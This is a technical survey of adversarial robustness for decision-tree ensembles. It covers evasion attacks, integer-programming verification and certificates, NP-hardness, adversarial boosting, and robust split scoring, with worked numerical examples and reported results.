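# Provably robust boosted stumps and trees: certified defences of tree ensembles against adversarial examples

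## Tree ensembles, adversarial examples and what a certificate states

A provably robust tree ensemble is a classifier that comes with a proof, for a given input, that no change up to a stated size alters the predicted class. Such proofs are a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Most research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks. Trees have received less attention, although they remain common for tabular data in health care and finance, as Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos note in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025). Trees are not inherently safer than neural networks. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attacked boosted ensembles of 200 trees that classify images of handwritten digits, and caused errors with changes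 that look like faint noise to a person.

### Trees, forests and boosting

At each internal node, a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold and sends the input left or right. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a value. In the two-class case, which most of this literature covers, the value is a real number whose sign gives the class, +1 or −1.

Each comparison on the path from the root to a leaf restricts one feature to an interval. The inputs that reach a given leaf therefore form a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the leaves' boxes cover the feature space without overlapping. A tree is thus a step function that is constant inside each box and jumps at the boundaries.

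A decision stump is a tree with a single split. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) write it as f(x) = w_l + w_r · 1[xⱼ ≥ b]. The stump returns w_l when feature j is below the threshold b, and w_l + w_r otherwise.

Standard software grows a tree greedily from the root. At each node it tries the available features and thresholds and keeps the split with the best score, for instance the one that separates the classes most cleanly. Most of these scores ignore how far the training points lie from the threshold. A split very close to many points does not reduce ordinary accuracy, but it lets an attacker move those points across the threshold with small changes.

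Practitioners seldom use one tree alone. A random forest trains many trees separately, each on a random part of the data, and averages their outputs or takes a vote. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to reduce the loss that the earlier ones left. XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, appeared in 17 of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, cover both kinds of ensemble with one definition, a sum of trees:

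F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_T(x)

The sign of F(x) is the predicted class. If y is the true label, the margin yF(x) is positive exactly when the prediction is right. In their experiments, Andriushchenko and Hein use the exponential loss, exp(−yF(x)), which shrinks as the margin grows. This loss is convenient for boosting because when a new tree f joins the ensemble, the loss becomes exp(−yF(x)) · exp(−yf(x)), and the first factor acts as a fixed weight on the training point. A point with margin +2 has a weight of about 0.14 and a point with margin −2 a weight of about 7.4, so the second point has much more influence on how the new tree is fitted.

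### The attacker and the robust loss

In most of this work, the attacker may change every feature independently by up to ε, which limits the l∞ norm, the largest single change. The points the attacker can reach from an input x form a box, [x₁ − ε, x₁ + ε] × … × [x_d − ε, x_d + ε]. Each leaf of a tree also covers a box, and much of the reason the l∞ attacker suits trees so well is that comparing these boxes shows what the attacker can do. Other attackers are limited in the l₁ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), the l₂ norm (their Euclidean length) or the l₀ norm (the number of features changed). Because one ε applies to every feature, the scale of the features matters, so Andriushchenko and Hein first rescale them all to run from 0 to 1.

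The usual training objective comes from research on neural networks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to state the set of allowed perturbations first and then to minimise the worst loss that any of them can cause. For n training points and a loss L on the margin, the problem reads:

minimise over F:  Σᵢ max { L(yᵢ F(xᵢ + δ)) : |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every feature j }

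The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. Since L falls as the margin rises, the largest loss in the box is the loss at the smallest margin. Computing or bounding that worst-case margin is the central technical task for tree ensembles. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner problem for neural networks by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This method doesn't work for trees, because a tree is a step function and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

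In older work, "robust boosting" means boosting that tolerates outliers and wrong labels in the training data, which is easy to confuse with robustness to adversarial examples in a literature search. If a training point has the wrong label, a good model gives it a large negative margin. Under the exponential loss, the point's weight then grows without limit, and later trees are distorted to fit it. Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, showed the effect on an artificial problem with 21 two-valued features that a plain majority vote classifies perfectly. After Freund flipped each label with probability 0.1, the majority vote was still the best rule, but the performance of two standard boosting methods, AdaBoost and LogitBoost, degraded severely.

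According to *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that for any rate of random label noise below one half and any convex loss of the usual boosting kind, there is a data distribution on which minimising that loss fails to reach useful accuracy. Freund's remedy was a non-convex loss that gives little weight to points far on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

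The older sense of robustness is still in use. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) also solves a min-max problem, but the maximum is over probability distributions close to the training data, and the guarantees limit the damage from wrong labels. They do not cover test inputs that someone has shifted by ε. Training a model against such shifts, in turn, gives it no particular protection from wrong labels.

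### Attacks and certificates

The standard measure is the robust test error, the share of test points for which some allowed change, including no change at all, leads to a wrong prediction. It is never lower than the ordinary test error. Points that are wrong from the start must be counted, because otherwise a useless classifier that always returns the same class would have an error of zero.

For a large ensemble, the exact robust test error may take too long to compute, so researchers compute lower and upper bounds instead. An attack searches the box around a test point for a point that the model misclassifies. If it finds one, the test point is not robust, so the share of test points where the attack succeeds is a lower bound on the robust test error. A failed attack doesn't prove that the test point is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. A certificate is a proof that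 the box contains no misclassified point, so the share of test points without a certificate is an upper bound. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports both bounds for neural networks, and the same reasoning applies to trees.

A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained an XGBoost model to recognise phishing web addresses and measured its accuracy under attack, averaged over radii from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The average was 0.980 under an attack called ZOO, close to the clean accuracy of 0.981, but 0.362 under the Square Attack. ZOO estimates a gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and measuring the effect on the model's score. Inside a leaf's box the score is constant, so the estimate is zero and the attack moves at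 random. In a separate test with repeated gradient estimates, increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change the result. The Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, so flat regions hinder it less. Even 0.362 is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker.

A sound verification method never certifies a vulnerable point, and one that is also complete certifies every robust point. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness for neural networks, counts certifying a robust point as a true positive, so soundness means no false positives and completeness means no false negatives. Without soundness, a certificate guarantees nothing. Many practical methods give up completeness for speed, so when they fail to certify a point, the model may be vulnerable there or the method may be too weak to prove that it is robust.

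Even a complete method can run out of time. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used an exact solver to check a random forest that detects attacks in network traffic. At ε = 0.5, on standardised features, the certified share of attack records was between 98.8% and 99.3%, a range rather than a single figure because the solver left some records undecided.

### Checking one tree, and why a sum is harder

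A single tree is easy to check exactly. The attacker can reach a leaf if and only if the leaf's box overlaps the ε-box around x, so the check lists the overlapping leaves and takes the worst value among them.

Suppose a tree of depth 2 splits first on x₁ at 0.5. It then splits on x₂, at 0.3 in the left branch and at 0.65 in the right. The input is x = (0.45, 0.70) and its true label is +1.

| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Value | Smallest l∞ change that takes x there |
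|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ < 0.5 and x₂ < 0.3 | −0.8 | just over 0.40 |
| B | x₁ < 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.3 | +0.9 | 0 (x starts here) |
| C | x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ < 0.65 | +0.5 | just over 0.05 |
| D | x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.65 | −0.4 | 0.05 |

At ε = 0.04 the reachable box runs from 0.41 to 0.49 in x₁ and from 0.66 to 0.74 in x₂. It touches only leaf B, so the worst value is +0.9 and the tree is certified at x. At ε = 0.1 the box runs from 0.35 to 0.55 in x₁ and from 0.60 to 0.80 in x₂. It touches B, C and D, so the worst value is −0.4, and the point (0.50, 0.70) is an adversarial example. The last column shows that the nearest leaf with a wrong sign is D, at distance 0.05, so the tree is robust at x exactly when the radius is below 0.05.

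Instead of writing out the boxes, a program can walk down from the root and, at each node, follow every branch that the interval [xⱼ − ε, xⱼ + ε] allows, sometimes both. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that the running time grows only linearly with the number of nodes, and that the same walk yields the exact smallest adversarial change. The method is sound and complete.

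Now add a second tree, a stump that returns −0.3 when x₁ < 0.40 and +0.6 otherwise. At ε = 0.1 the attacker can reach both of its leaves, so its worst value is −0.3. Each tree on its own can be fooled. It is tempting to add the two worst values, −0.4 and −0.3, and conclude that the ensemble may fall to −0.7. But the first tree returns −0.4 only if x₁ is at least 0.5, and the stump returns −0.3 only if x₁ is below 0.40. No input does both. The combinations that some input can produce are:

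- x₁ below 0.40: 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6
- x₁ from 0.40 up to 0.50: 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5
- x₁ at 0.50 or above, x₂ below 0.65: 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1
- x₁ at 0.50 or above, x₂ at 0.65 or above: −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2

The true worst-case margin is 0.2, so the ensemble is robust at x although neither member is. The exponential loss is 0.22 at the clean point, and an attacker can raise it to 0.82. Adding the members' separate worst cases would put it at 2.01.

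That sum is the tree-wise bound. It is sound because the true worst case can never be lower than the sum of the trees' individual worst cases, and computing it takes one quick pass over each tree. It is incomplete, as the example shows. Finding the exact answer requires a search over combinations of leaves, one per tree, whose boxes all share a point inside the ε-box. With 100 trees and three reachable leaves in each, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

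### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers one input, one norm and one radius. A proof for l∞ changes of up to 0.1 does not rule out a successful attack that changes a single feature by 0.5. The proof also does not determine which radius matters. Gerlach and colleagues remark that, to their knowledge, researchers have picked the radii for each dataset arbitrarily. They propose instead to find the radius at which attacks reduce an ordinary random forest's accuracy by about a tenth. This makes the choice repeatable but still gives little information about how much a real attacker could change an input.

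Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a classifier on real-valued features cannot be robust at every input if it predicts more than one class. On any path between two points of different classes, taken in steps shorter than ε, the prediction must change at some step, and the points on either side of that step are not robust. This rules out certifying such a classifier everywhere if it must always answer. Their conclusion that efforts at robustness certification are futile goes too far, because certificates at chosen points remain true whatever happens elsewhere. A model can also be allowed to decline to answer near its decision boundary, and Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, describe how to convert an existing classifier in this way.

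Each certificate is a proof about one test point, but the certified rate over a test set is only an estimate of the rate on new data. If 90% of 500 test points have certificates, the sampling error is roughly 2.6 percentage points either way at the usual 95% level. Calzavara and colleagues show how much chance can affect measured robustness with a small tree that scores 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on another that differs only slightly. Their stricter measure, which also requires the prediction to withstand attack at all points near each test point, gives 0.4 on both.

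The estimate also assumes that new data resemble the old. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) argues that this assumption often fails in security work such as malware detection. In Zaro's experiment, ε = 0.2 let an attacker roughly double the typical feature among the 42 they controlled. At that setting, the solver certified at least 99.8% of the tested attack records for the random forest and 100.0%, after rounding, for XGBoost. Zaro then retrained both models six times, each time leaving out a different family of attacks and testing the models on it. The forest caught 76.2% of the unseen attacks on average and XGBoost 40.2%. For port scans, in which an intruder probes a machine for open entry points, XGBoost caught about 10%. The certificates were still correct, but they covered small changes to attacks that the models had already learned, and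 a new kind of attack can lie far outside every box that the solver checked.

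## 2016: finding the smallest evasion with integer programming

An exact check of an ensemble has to search over combinations of leaves, and there are far too many to list. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph handed this search to a general-purpose optimisation solver. Their paper first appeared in September 2015, and the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning followed in June 2016. Kantchelian and colleagues look for the smallest evasion, the nearest input x′ that the model classifies differently from x:

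minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ for which F(x′) and F(x) have different signs

The distance d can be the l₀, l₁, l₂ or l∞ norm. If the model classifies x correctly, the minimum distance is the exact radius within which the model is robust at x. One calculation therefore gives both the best possible attack and a certificate for every smaller radius.

### Why the problem is NP-hard

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three true-or-false variables with "or", and any of them may be negated. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true.

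Each clause can be turned into a small tree. For the clause "a or not b or c", the tree tests a, then b, then c, and returns 1 as soon as one of them makes the clause true. It returns 0 only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. For a formula with m clauses, the trees' outputs sum to m only when the assignment satisfies every clause. With a decision threshold of m, the ensemble therefore predicts the positive class for exactly the satisfying assignments.

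If the input with every variable set to 0 satisfies the formula, the 3-SAT problem is solved. If it doesn't, evading the ensemble from that input means finding a satisfying assignment. A fast method for evading every tree ensemble would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does.

The trees in this construction are at most three levels deep, so the problem is NP-hard even for trees this shallow. Even deciding whether an evasion exists at any distance is NP-hard. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The ensembles that boosting produces from real data can be much easier, and the solver handled many of them.

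### The integer program

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The ensemble from the previous section, a tree of depth 2 plus a stump, is small enough to write out as one. Its input was x = (0.45, 0.70), with a score of 1.5 and the true label +1. The program has these variables:

- f₁ and f₂, the features of the changed input, which can take any value from 0 to 1.
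- A 0-or-1 variable for each split: p₁ for "x₁ < 0.5", p₂ for "x₂ < 0.3", p₃ for "x₂ < 0.65" and p₄ for "x₁ < 0.40". The variable is 1 when the statement is true. If several trees contain the same split, they share one variable.
- A 0-or-1 variable for each leaf: r_A to r_D for the tree, and r_E (value −0.3) and r_G (value +0.6) for the stump.

Linear constraints make these variables behave like the trees. For a split at threshold t, with τ standing for a tiny positive number, the constraint is:

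t(1 − p) ≤ f ≤ 1 − p(1 − t + τ)

If p = 1, f must lie between 0 and t − τ, which is just below the threshold t. If p = 0, f must lie between t and 1.

Further constraints link each leaf to the splits on its path. An input reaches leaf D when x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.65, so the program requires r_D ≤ 1 − p₁, r_D ≤ 1 − p₃ and r_D ≥ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₃) − 1. The first two constraints keep r_D at 0 unless both conditions hold, and the third forces it to 1 when they do.

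One last constraint demands a wrong prediction:

−0.8r_A + 0.9r_B + 0.5r_C − 0.4r_D − 0.3r_E + 0.6r_G < 0

Both trees read the same f₁ and f₂, so the program, unlike the tree-wise bound, never combines leaves that no single input can reach.

The smallest evasion leaves x₁ unchanged and lowers x₂ to just under 0.3. The tree then returns −0.8 and the stump +0.6, for a total of −0.2. The ensemble is therefore robust at x up to an l∞ radius of 0.40, although a change of 0.05 is enough to flip the prediction of the tree alone.

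Only the objective depends on the norm. Each feature i gets an extra variable bᵢ:

| Norm | Extra constraints | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| l₁ | bᵢ is at least the absolute change in feature i | the sum of the bᵢ |
| l₀ | bᵢ is 0 or 1, and feature i can change only if bᵢ = 1 | the sum of the bᵢ |
| l∞ | as for l₁, and a single variable B is at least as large as every bᵢ | B |
| l₂ | as for l₁ | the sum of the squares bᵢ² |

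The l₂ objective is quadratic, which makes the program harder to solve.

The program grows in proportion to the number of trees and, for full trees, doubles in size with each extra level of depth. By Kantchelian and colleagues' formula, 1,000 trees of depth 4 on images of 784 pixels need at most about 33,000 variables and 112,000 constraints. Solvers can load a problem of this size easily, but the search is slow. The solver first solves an easier problem in which the 0-or-1 variables can take fractional values, then branches on the variables whose values are fractional. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially.

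### A fixed radius turns the search into a yes-or-no question

Measuring robust test error only requires knowing whether an evasion exists within ε of each test point, so the integer program drops its objective and constrains every feature to stay within ε of its original value. Any solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that no solution exists certifies that the point is robust within ε.

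This version is often easier to solve because any split whose threshold lies outside the interval from xⱼ − ε to xⱼ + ε has a known outcome, so its variable becomes a constant. In the example, at ε = 0.1, x₂ cannot fall below 0.60, which fixes p₂ and rules out leaf A. The solver can also stop at the first evasion it finds instead of searching for the nearest one. Andriushchenko and Hein adapted the program in this way to compute the exact robust test error of their boosted trees.

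A binary search over ε will still find the smallest distance, as Chen and colleagues point out in their paper on verification. If the distance lies between 0 and 1, ten yes-or-no questions narrow it to an interval about 0.001 wide.

### How easily boosted trees gave way

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their attack on models trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They trained on 11,876 images and attacked 100 test images that every model classified correctly. The boosted model, built with XGBoost, had 1,000 trees of depth 4. They compared it with two linear classifiers, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a small neural network, and a "convex polytope machine", which takes the maximum over several linear classifiers for each digit. In the 2016 version of the paper, they also tested a random forest and described both kinds of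 tree ensemble as extremely susceptible to evasion.

The boosted trees were among the most accurate models and the easiest to evade in every norm. The median image needed changes to only 8 of its 784 pixels. The solver found true minimum distances in l₀, l₁ and l∞ for the linear models and the polytope machine, so the trees' last place among these models is reliable. The comparison with the neural network and the support vector machine is less certain because Kantchelian and colleagues could attack those two only by following gradients, which may miss the nearest evasion.

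Chen and colleagues later trained a boosted model with the same number of trees, depth and learning rate, and ran the integer program on 100 test images. The smallest change that altered the model's prediction averaged 0.064 in l∞, or about 16 of the 255 steps between black and white. In l₁ it averaged 0.721, less in total than turning a single pixel from black to white. For a random forest of 1,000 trees, the l∞ average was higher, at 0.121.

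They also attacked the boosted model with a general method that uses only the predicted labels. The evasions it found had a mean l∞ distance of 0.168, more than two and a half times the true minimum.

Kantchelian and colleagues report that finding an exact answer took from a few seconds to 30 minutes per image. For l₂ distances, the solver always hit its one-hour limit, so those for trees are only the best it had found by then. On a 200-tree model for all ten digits, Chen and colleagues measured around 10 minutes per image. At that rate, checking the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set one after another would take 69 days. On two larger datasets, with ensembles of 100 and 300 trees of depth 8, their runs timed out.

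### Hardening by training on attacks

Kantchelian and colleagues also wanted to train a model that is harder to evade, which required hundreds of thousands of attacks. Their approximate method changes one pixel at a time, choosing a change that moves the score strongly towards the wrong class, until it has used up a budget of pixels. To avoid running the whole ensemble separately for each of the 784 pixels, the algorithm follows the image's path through each tree and considers only the pixels tested along it, because no other single change can affect that tree's output. It can change a pixel by up to its full range, so it can cross thresholds that the tiny steps of an attack like ZOO never reach. It finds a good evasion in less than a second.

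In the 2015 version of the paper, they attacked every training image by changing up to 10 pixels, added the results to the training set with their correct labels, and trained a new model of 1,000 trees. They repeated this 60 times and accumulated more than 700,000 attack images. The first few rounds made the model easier to evade, but by the end the median number of pixels needed to evade it had risen from 8 to 30. The model also tended to make slightly fewer errors on ordinary test images.

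The 2016 version, called adversarial boosting, moves the attacks inside the boosting process. Before adding each tree, the algorithm attacks every training image against the current ensemble, now changing up to 28 pixels per image, and fits the tree to the original and attacked images together. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million attack images. The trees had to grow from depth 4 to depth 6, but the model lost no accuracy. Kantchelian's doctoral thesis, *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, describes the hardened ensemble as five times less susceptible to evasion than ordinary tree ensembles. That figure can only refer to l₀, the norm used for the training attacks. It is also unproven, because the solver had still not finished with the hardened model after a day, and a closer evasion may exist.

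In l₁, l₂ and l∞, the hardened models of both versions were easier to evade than the original, so the hardening would have helped an attacker who makes small changes to many pixels.

Chen and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2019. Boosting never revises a finished tree, so the trees from the first rounds, which were trained only against attacks on a very small ensemble, remain in the final model and may be its weak point. Neural networks avoid this problem because adversarial training keeps adjusting all of their weights.

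This is plausible for adversarial boosting, but it doesn't explain the 2015 result, where each new model was trained from scratch on all the attack images collected so far and still became less robust in the other three norms. The choice of norm probably matters more. Suppose a model takes a vote among 59 background pixels, each of which counts as "ink" above a brightness of 0.01. An l₀ attacker has to change 30 of them to win the vote, while an l∞ attacker only has to brighten them all by slightly more than 0.01. Training on l₀ attacks encourages a model to spread its decision over many pixels, but does little to move its thresholds away from the data. Consistent with this, l∞ robustness improved on seven of eight datasets when Andriushchenko and Hein used the same recipe with l∞ attacks.

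### Square Attack examples in 2026

Training on attacks is still in use for tree ensembles. In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarev tried a simple form of it on classifiers for phishing addresses and for network intrusions (a dataset called UNSW-NB15). They perturbed training examples with the Square Attack at ε = 0.3 standard deviations, added enough of them to enlarge the training set by a quarter, and retrained each model once. Under the Square Attack, accuracy averaged over radii from 0 to 0.3 changed as follows:

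| Model and data | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, phishing | 0.372 | 0.755 | +0.383 |
| Random forest, phishing | 0.769 | 0.720 | −0.049 |
| XGBoost, intrusions | about 0.30 | about 0.37 | +0.075 |
| Random forest, intrusions | 0.184 | 0.340 | +0.156 |

For XGBoost on phishing, the gain came with a drop of only 0.001 in ordinary accuracy. The average makes the random forest on intrusions look better than it was, since it still classified only 7% of the test points correctly at the full radius. Rajhans and Khawarev suspect that ε = 0.3 was too aggressive for the phishing forest, which was already fairly robust, and recommend tuning the radius. Each comparison uses one training run and 300 test points, so the smaller changes may be partly due to chance.

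Retraining the whole model let every tree learn from the attack examples, unlike in adversarial boosting. But those examples were made to fool the old model, so the new one may have weaknesses they don't cover. The main test also used the same attack as the training, which favours the retrained models. There is some evidence of a broader benefit, since XGBoost on the intrusion data also improved against ZOO (by 0.045) and HopSkipJump (by 0.081), an attack that uses only predicted labels.

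The Square Attack could query the model only 150 times per point, so a longer attack might lower all of these scores. Rajhans and Khawarev did not run an exact solver on the retrained models, so the method yields no certificate for any input.

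## Early 2019: choosing splits by their worst-case score

Retraining on attack examples changes the data but not the rule for choosing splits, so a new tree can still place its thresholds right next to the training points. Chen and colleagues changed that rule in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, scoring each candidate split by how well it separates the classes after an attacker has moved the training points in the most damaging way.

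### The ambiguity set and the robust score

At each node, an ordinary greedy learner chooses the feature j and threshold η with the highest score S, which measures how well they split the node's training points into a left set and a right set. S may be the information gain (how much the split reduces uncertainty about the class) or the reduction in Gini impurity (how mixed the classes are). Boosting programs use an estimate of how much the split reduces the loss.

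Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten points in two dimensions. A horizontal split classifies eight of them correctly, an accuracy of 0.8. But the points lie so close to the split that an attacker who can move each one within a small box can reduce the accuracy to 0. A vertical split keeps an accuracy of 0.7 under any such attack. An ordinary learner picks the horizontal split because its accuracy is higher when there is no attack.

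A split tests a single feature, so only movement along that feature matters. A training point can change sides only if its value of feature j lies between η − ε and η + ε. Chen and colleagues call the points in this band the ambiguity set. All other points stay on their side under any allowed change. The robust score of a split is the lowest ordinary score that the attacker can bring about:

RS(j, η) = min S(left set, right set), over all ways to place the ambiguous points left or right

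The learner then chooses the j and η with the highest robust score, so training is a max-min problem. When ε = 0, this reduces to ordinary training.

Computing the robust score exactly requires a variable for each ambiguous point, set to 0 if the point goes left and 1 if it goes right. This is a 0-1 integer problem, which is NP-hard in general. Thirty ambiguous points already have more than a billion possible assignments. Every candidate split also requires solving a new problem, and HIGGS, a physics dataset with 10.5 million training points and 28 features, could require solving 294 million at the root of a single tree. Chen and colleagues therefore approximate the robust score, using one method for single trees and another for boosting.

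The radius, and so the width of the band around the threshold, can differ from feature to feature. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, also let the width depend on the direction of the change. They tested this on a detector of spam links on Twitter, where a spammer can increase some features easily but can decrease them only at a cost. By their own measure of cost, their best model was 10.6 times as costly to evade as an ordinary model.

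### Information gain: balancing the class proportions

With two classes, the information gain depends only on how many points of each class go left. Points of the same class are interchangeable, which makes this case far easier than the general integer problem.

Suppose the node holds N₀ points of class 0 and N₁ of class 1, of which n₀ and n₁ go left. If n₀/N₀ equals n₁/N₁, both sides have the same mix of classes as the whole node, so the split gains nothing. Chen and colleagues prove that if n₀/N₀ is the smaller fraction, moving one more class 0 point to the left lowers the gain, as long as n₀/N₀ doesn't exceed n₁/N₁ after the move. The same holds with the classes exchanged. The attacker should therefore bring the two fractions as close together as possible.

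The algorithm tries every possible number of ambiguous class 0 points on the left. For each, it calculates how many class 1 points would balance the fractions, rounds that number up and down, and limits it to the points available. It keeps the combination with the smallest gap.

Suppose a node has ten points of each class, and a threshold puts eight class 0 points and one class 1 point on the left. The information gain is 0.397 bits. Now suppose two of the class 0 points on the left and four of the class 1 points on the right are ambiguous. If all six cross the threshold, the left side holds six of the ten class 0 points and five of the ten class 1 points, and the gain falls to 0.007 bits.

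The result is still an approximation, because two assignments with the same gap can have different gains. The method is also slow, because the time for one split grows with the square of the number of points at the node, whereas ordinary training takes little more than linear time. Vos and Verwer later found a formula that gives the worst-case Gini score in constant time, in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020). They also try more thresholds. Chen and colleagues consider only the midpoints between neighbouring training values, but the best robust threshold may lie exactly ε from a training point, where that point enters or leaves the ambiguity set.

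### Boosting: four cases instead of all assignments

In boosting, points of the same class are no longer interchangeable, because the earlier trees fit some of them better than others. XGBoost describes each point by two numbers, the first and second derivatives of its loss with respect to the current prediction. If G and H are the sums of these derivatives over the node, and the subscripts L and R mark the sums over its two sides, the score of a split is:

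S = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ) ] − γ

The constants λ and γ penalise complex trees. Chen and colleagues compute this score for only four placements of the ambiguous points:

1. every point stays where it is;
2. all of them go right;
3. all of them go left;
4. they swap sides, so those on the left go right and those on the right go left.

The method uses the lowest of the four scores as the robust score. Each score takes only a few sums to compute, so the extra work per threshold is constant and the method can handle millions of training points.

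The minimum over four assignments can never be lower than the minimum over all of them, so the approximation errs in one direction: it can make a split look safer than it is. A node with six negative and six positive points shows by how much. Four negatives are certain to go left and four positives are certain to go right. One negative and one positive lie just left of the threshold, and another such pair lies just right of it. With squared loss, a current prediction of 0 for every point, labels of −1 and +1, and λ = γ = 0, the scores are:

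| Placement of the ambiguous points | Left side | Right side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No move | 5 negative, 1 positive | 1 negative, 5 positive | 2.67 |
| All right | 4 negative | 2 negative, 6 positive | 3.00 |
| All left | 6 negative, 2 positive | 4 positive | 3.00 |
| Swap | 5 negative, 1 positive | 1 negative, 5 positive | 2.67 |
| Positives left, negatives right | 4 negative, 2 positive | 2 negative, 4 positive | 0.67 |

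The method gives this split a robust score of 2.67, but the true value is 0.67. Suppose a split on a different feature puts three negatives alone on the left and has no ambiguous points. It scores 2.00 with or without an attack, so the method rejects it. Yet it classifies nine of the twelve points correctly under any attack, while the chosen split guarantees only eight.

Errors of this kind were common in practice. Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the original heuristic with a greedy search, which takes the ambiguous points one at a time and puts each on the side where it worsens the score more. They compared the two methods on every split evaluated during training on four datasets. The greedy search found a worse case in 88.0% of splits on MNIST 2 vs. 6 and in 99.7% on a small breast cancer dataset. It found a milder case in at most 8.6% of splits. The greedy search isn't exact either,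 so the true worst cases may be worse than the ones it found.

Their boosted models were also harder to evade, with an exact minimum l∞ distance to an adversarial example that was on average 1.25 times that of models trained with the original method. The better search may not explain all of this, because they also tuned the training radius. On ijcnn1, a dataset about engine misfires, they used 0.02 instead of 0.2. For random forests, where both methods used the same radius, the average factor was 1.7. The largest gain was again on ijcnn1, but the new forest's accuracy there was 92.3%, while always predicting the most common class would give 90.5%.

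### Why the training gives no certificate

Even an exact robust score would not bound the robust loss of a boosted ensemble. Chen and colleagues changed only how XGBoost scores its splits, and the derivatives in that score still come from the earlier trees' predictions at each point's original position. An attacker who pushes a point across the new threshold may also push it across thresholds in earlier trees, and the score does not include the resulting change in those trees' predictions.

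Training with radius ε therefore doesn't prove that the model is robust within ε at any point, even a training point. Andriushchenko and Hein describe the method as an approximation "without any guarantees". To measure a finished model's robustness, Chen and colleagues had to run the integer program on it, which was feasible only for the small and medium-sized two-class models. They later built a faster verifier and applied it to a 200-tree MNIST model trained with the robust score. The verifier certified 78% of the test images at ε = 0.2 and took 12.6 seconds per image.

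### What the robust score achieved

For single trees, Chen and colleagues used the information-gain method on three small datasets. They attacked up to 100 correctly classified test points per dataset and report the average exact minimum l∞ distance, with all features scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary → robust | Exact distance, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94.2% → 94.8% | 0.173 → 0.463 |
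| Diabetes | 74.7% → 68.8% | 0.060 → 0.203 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 92.9% → 98.6% | 0.096 → 0.358 |

They suggest that accuracy sometimes rose because the robust score favours thresholds with few points nearby, which also protects against random noise in the training data. The ionosphere test set has only 70 points, so the gain there amounts to four more correct predictions.

They tested boosted ensembles on eleven datasets and measured the distance at which an attack that uses only predicted labels succeeded. Where the integer program could finish, they added the exact minimum. The table gives eight of the datasets, with the ordinary model's figure before each arrow and the robust model's after it:

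| Dataset | Trees | Training ε | Accuracy | Attack distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 200 | 0.3 | 98.0% → 98.0% | 0.072 → 0.373 | – |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.168 → 0.406 | 0.064 → 0.315 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 200 | 0.1 | 90.3% → 90.3% | 0.049 → 0.156 | – |
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.3 | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.215 → 0.411 | 0.201 → 0.406 |
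| Diabetes | 20 | 0.2 | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.060 → 0.139 | 0.047 → 0.114 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 0.1 | 98.0% → 95.9% | 0.047 → 0.054 | 0.031 → 0.037 |
| cod-rna (RNA sequences) | 80 | 0.2 | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.053 → 0.062 | 0.034 → 0.054 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.05 | 76.0% → 70.9% | 0.014 → 0.022 | – |

The attack distance rose on all eleven datasets. Accuracy barely fell on the image datasets, probably because most MNIST pixels are either black or white and a threshold halfway between them separates the classes just as well. The robust model lost 5.1 percentage points of accuracy on HIGGS and 8.5 on cod-rna, where its error rate more than tripled.

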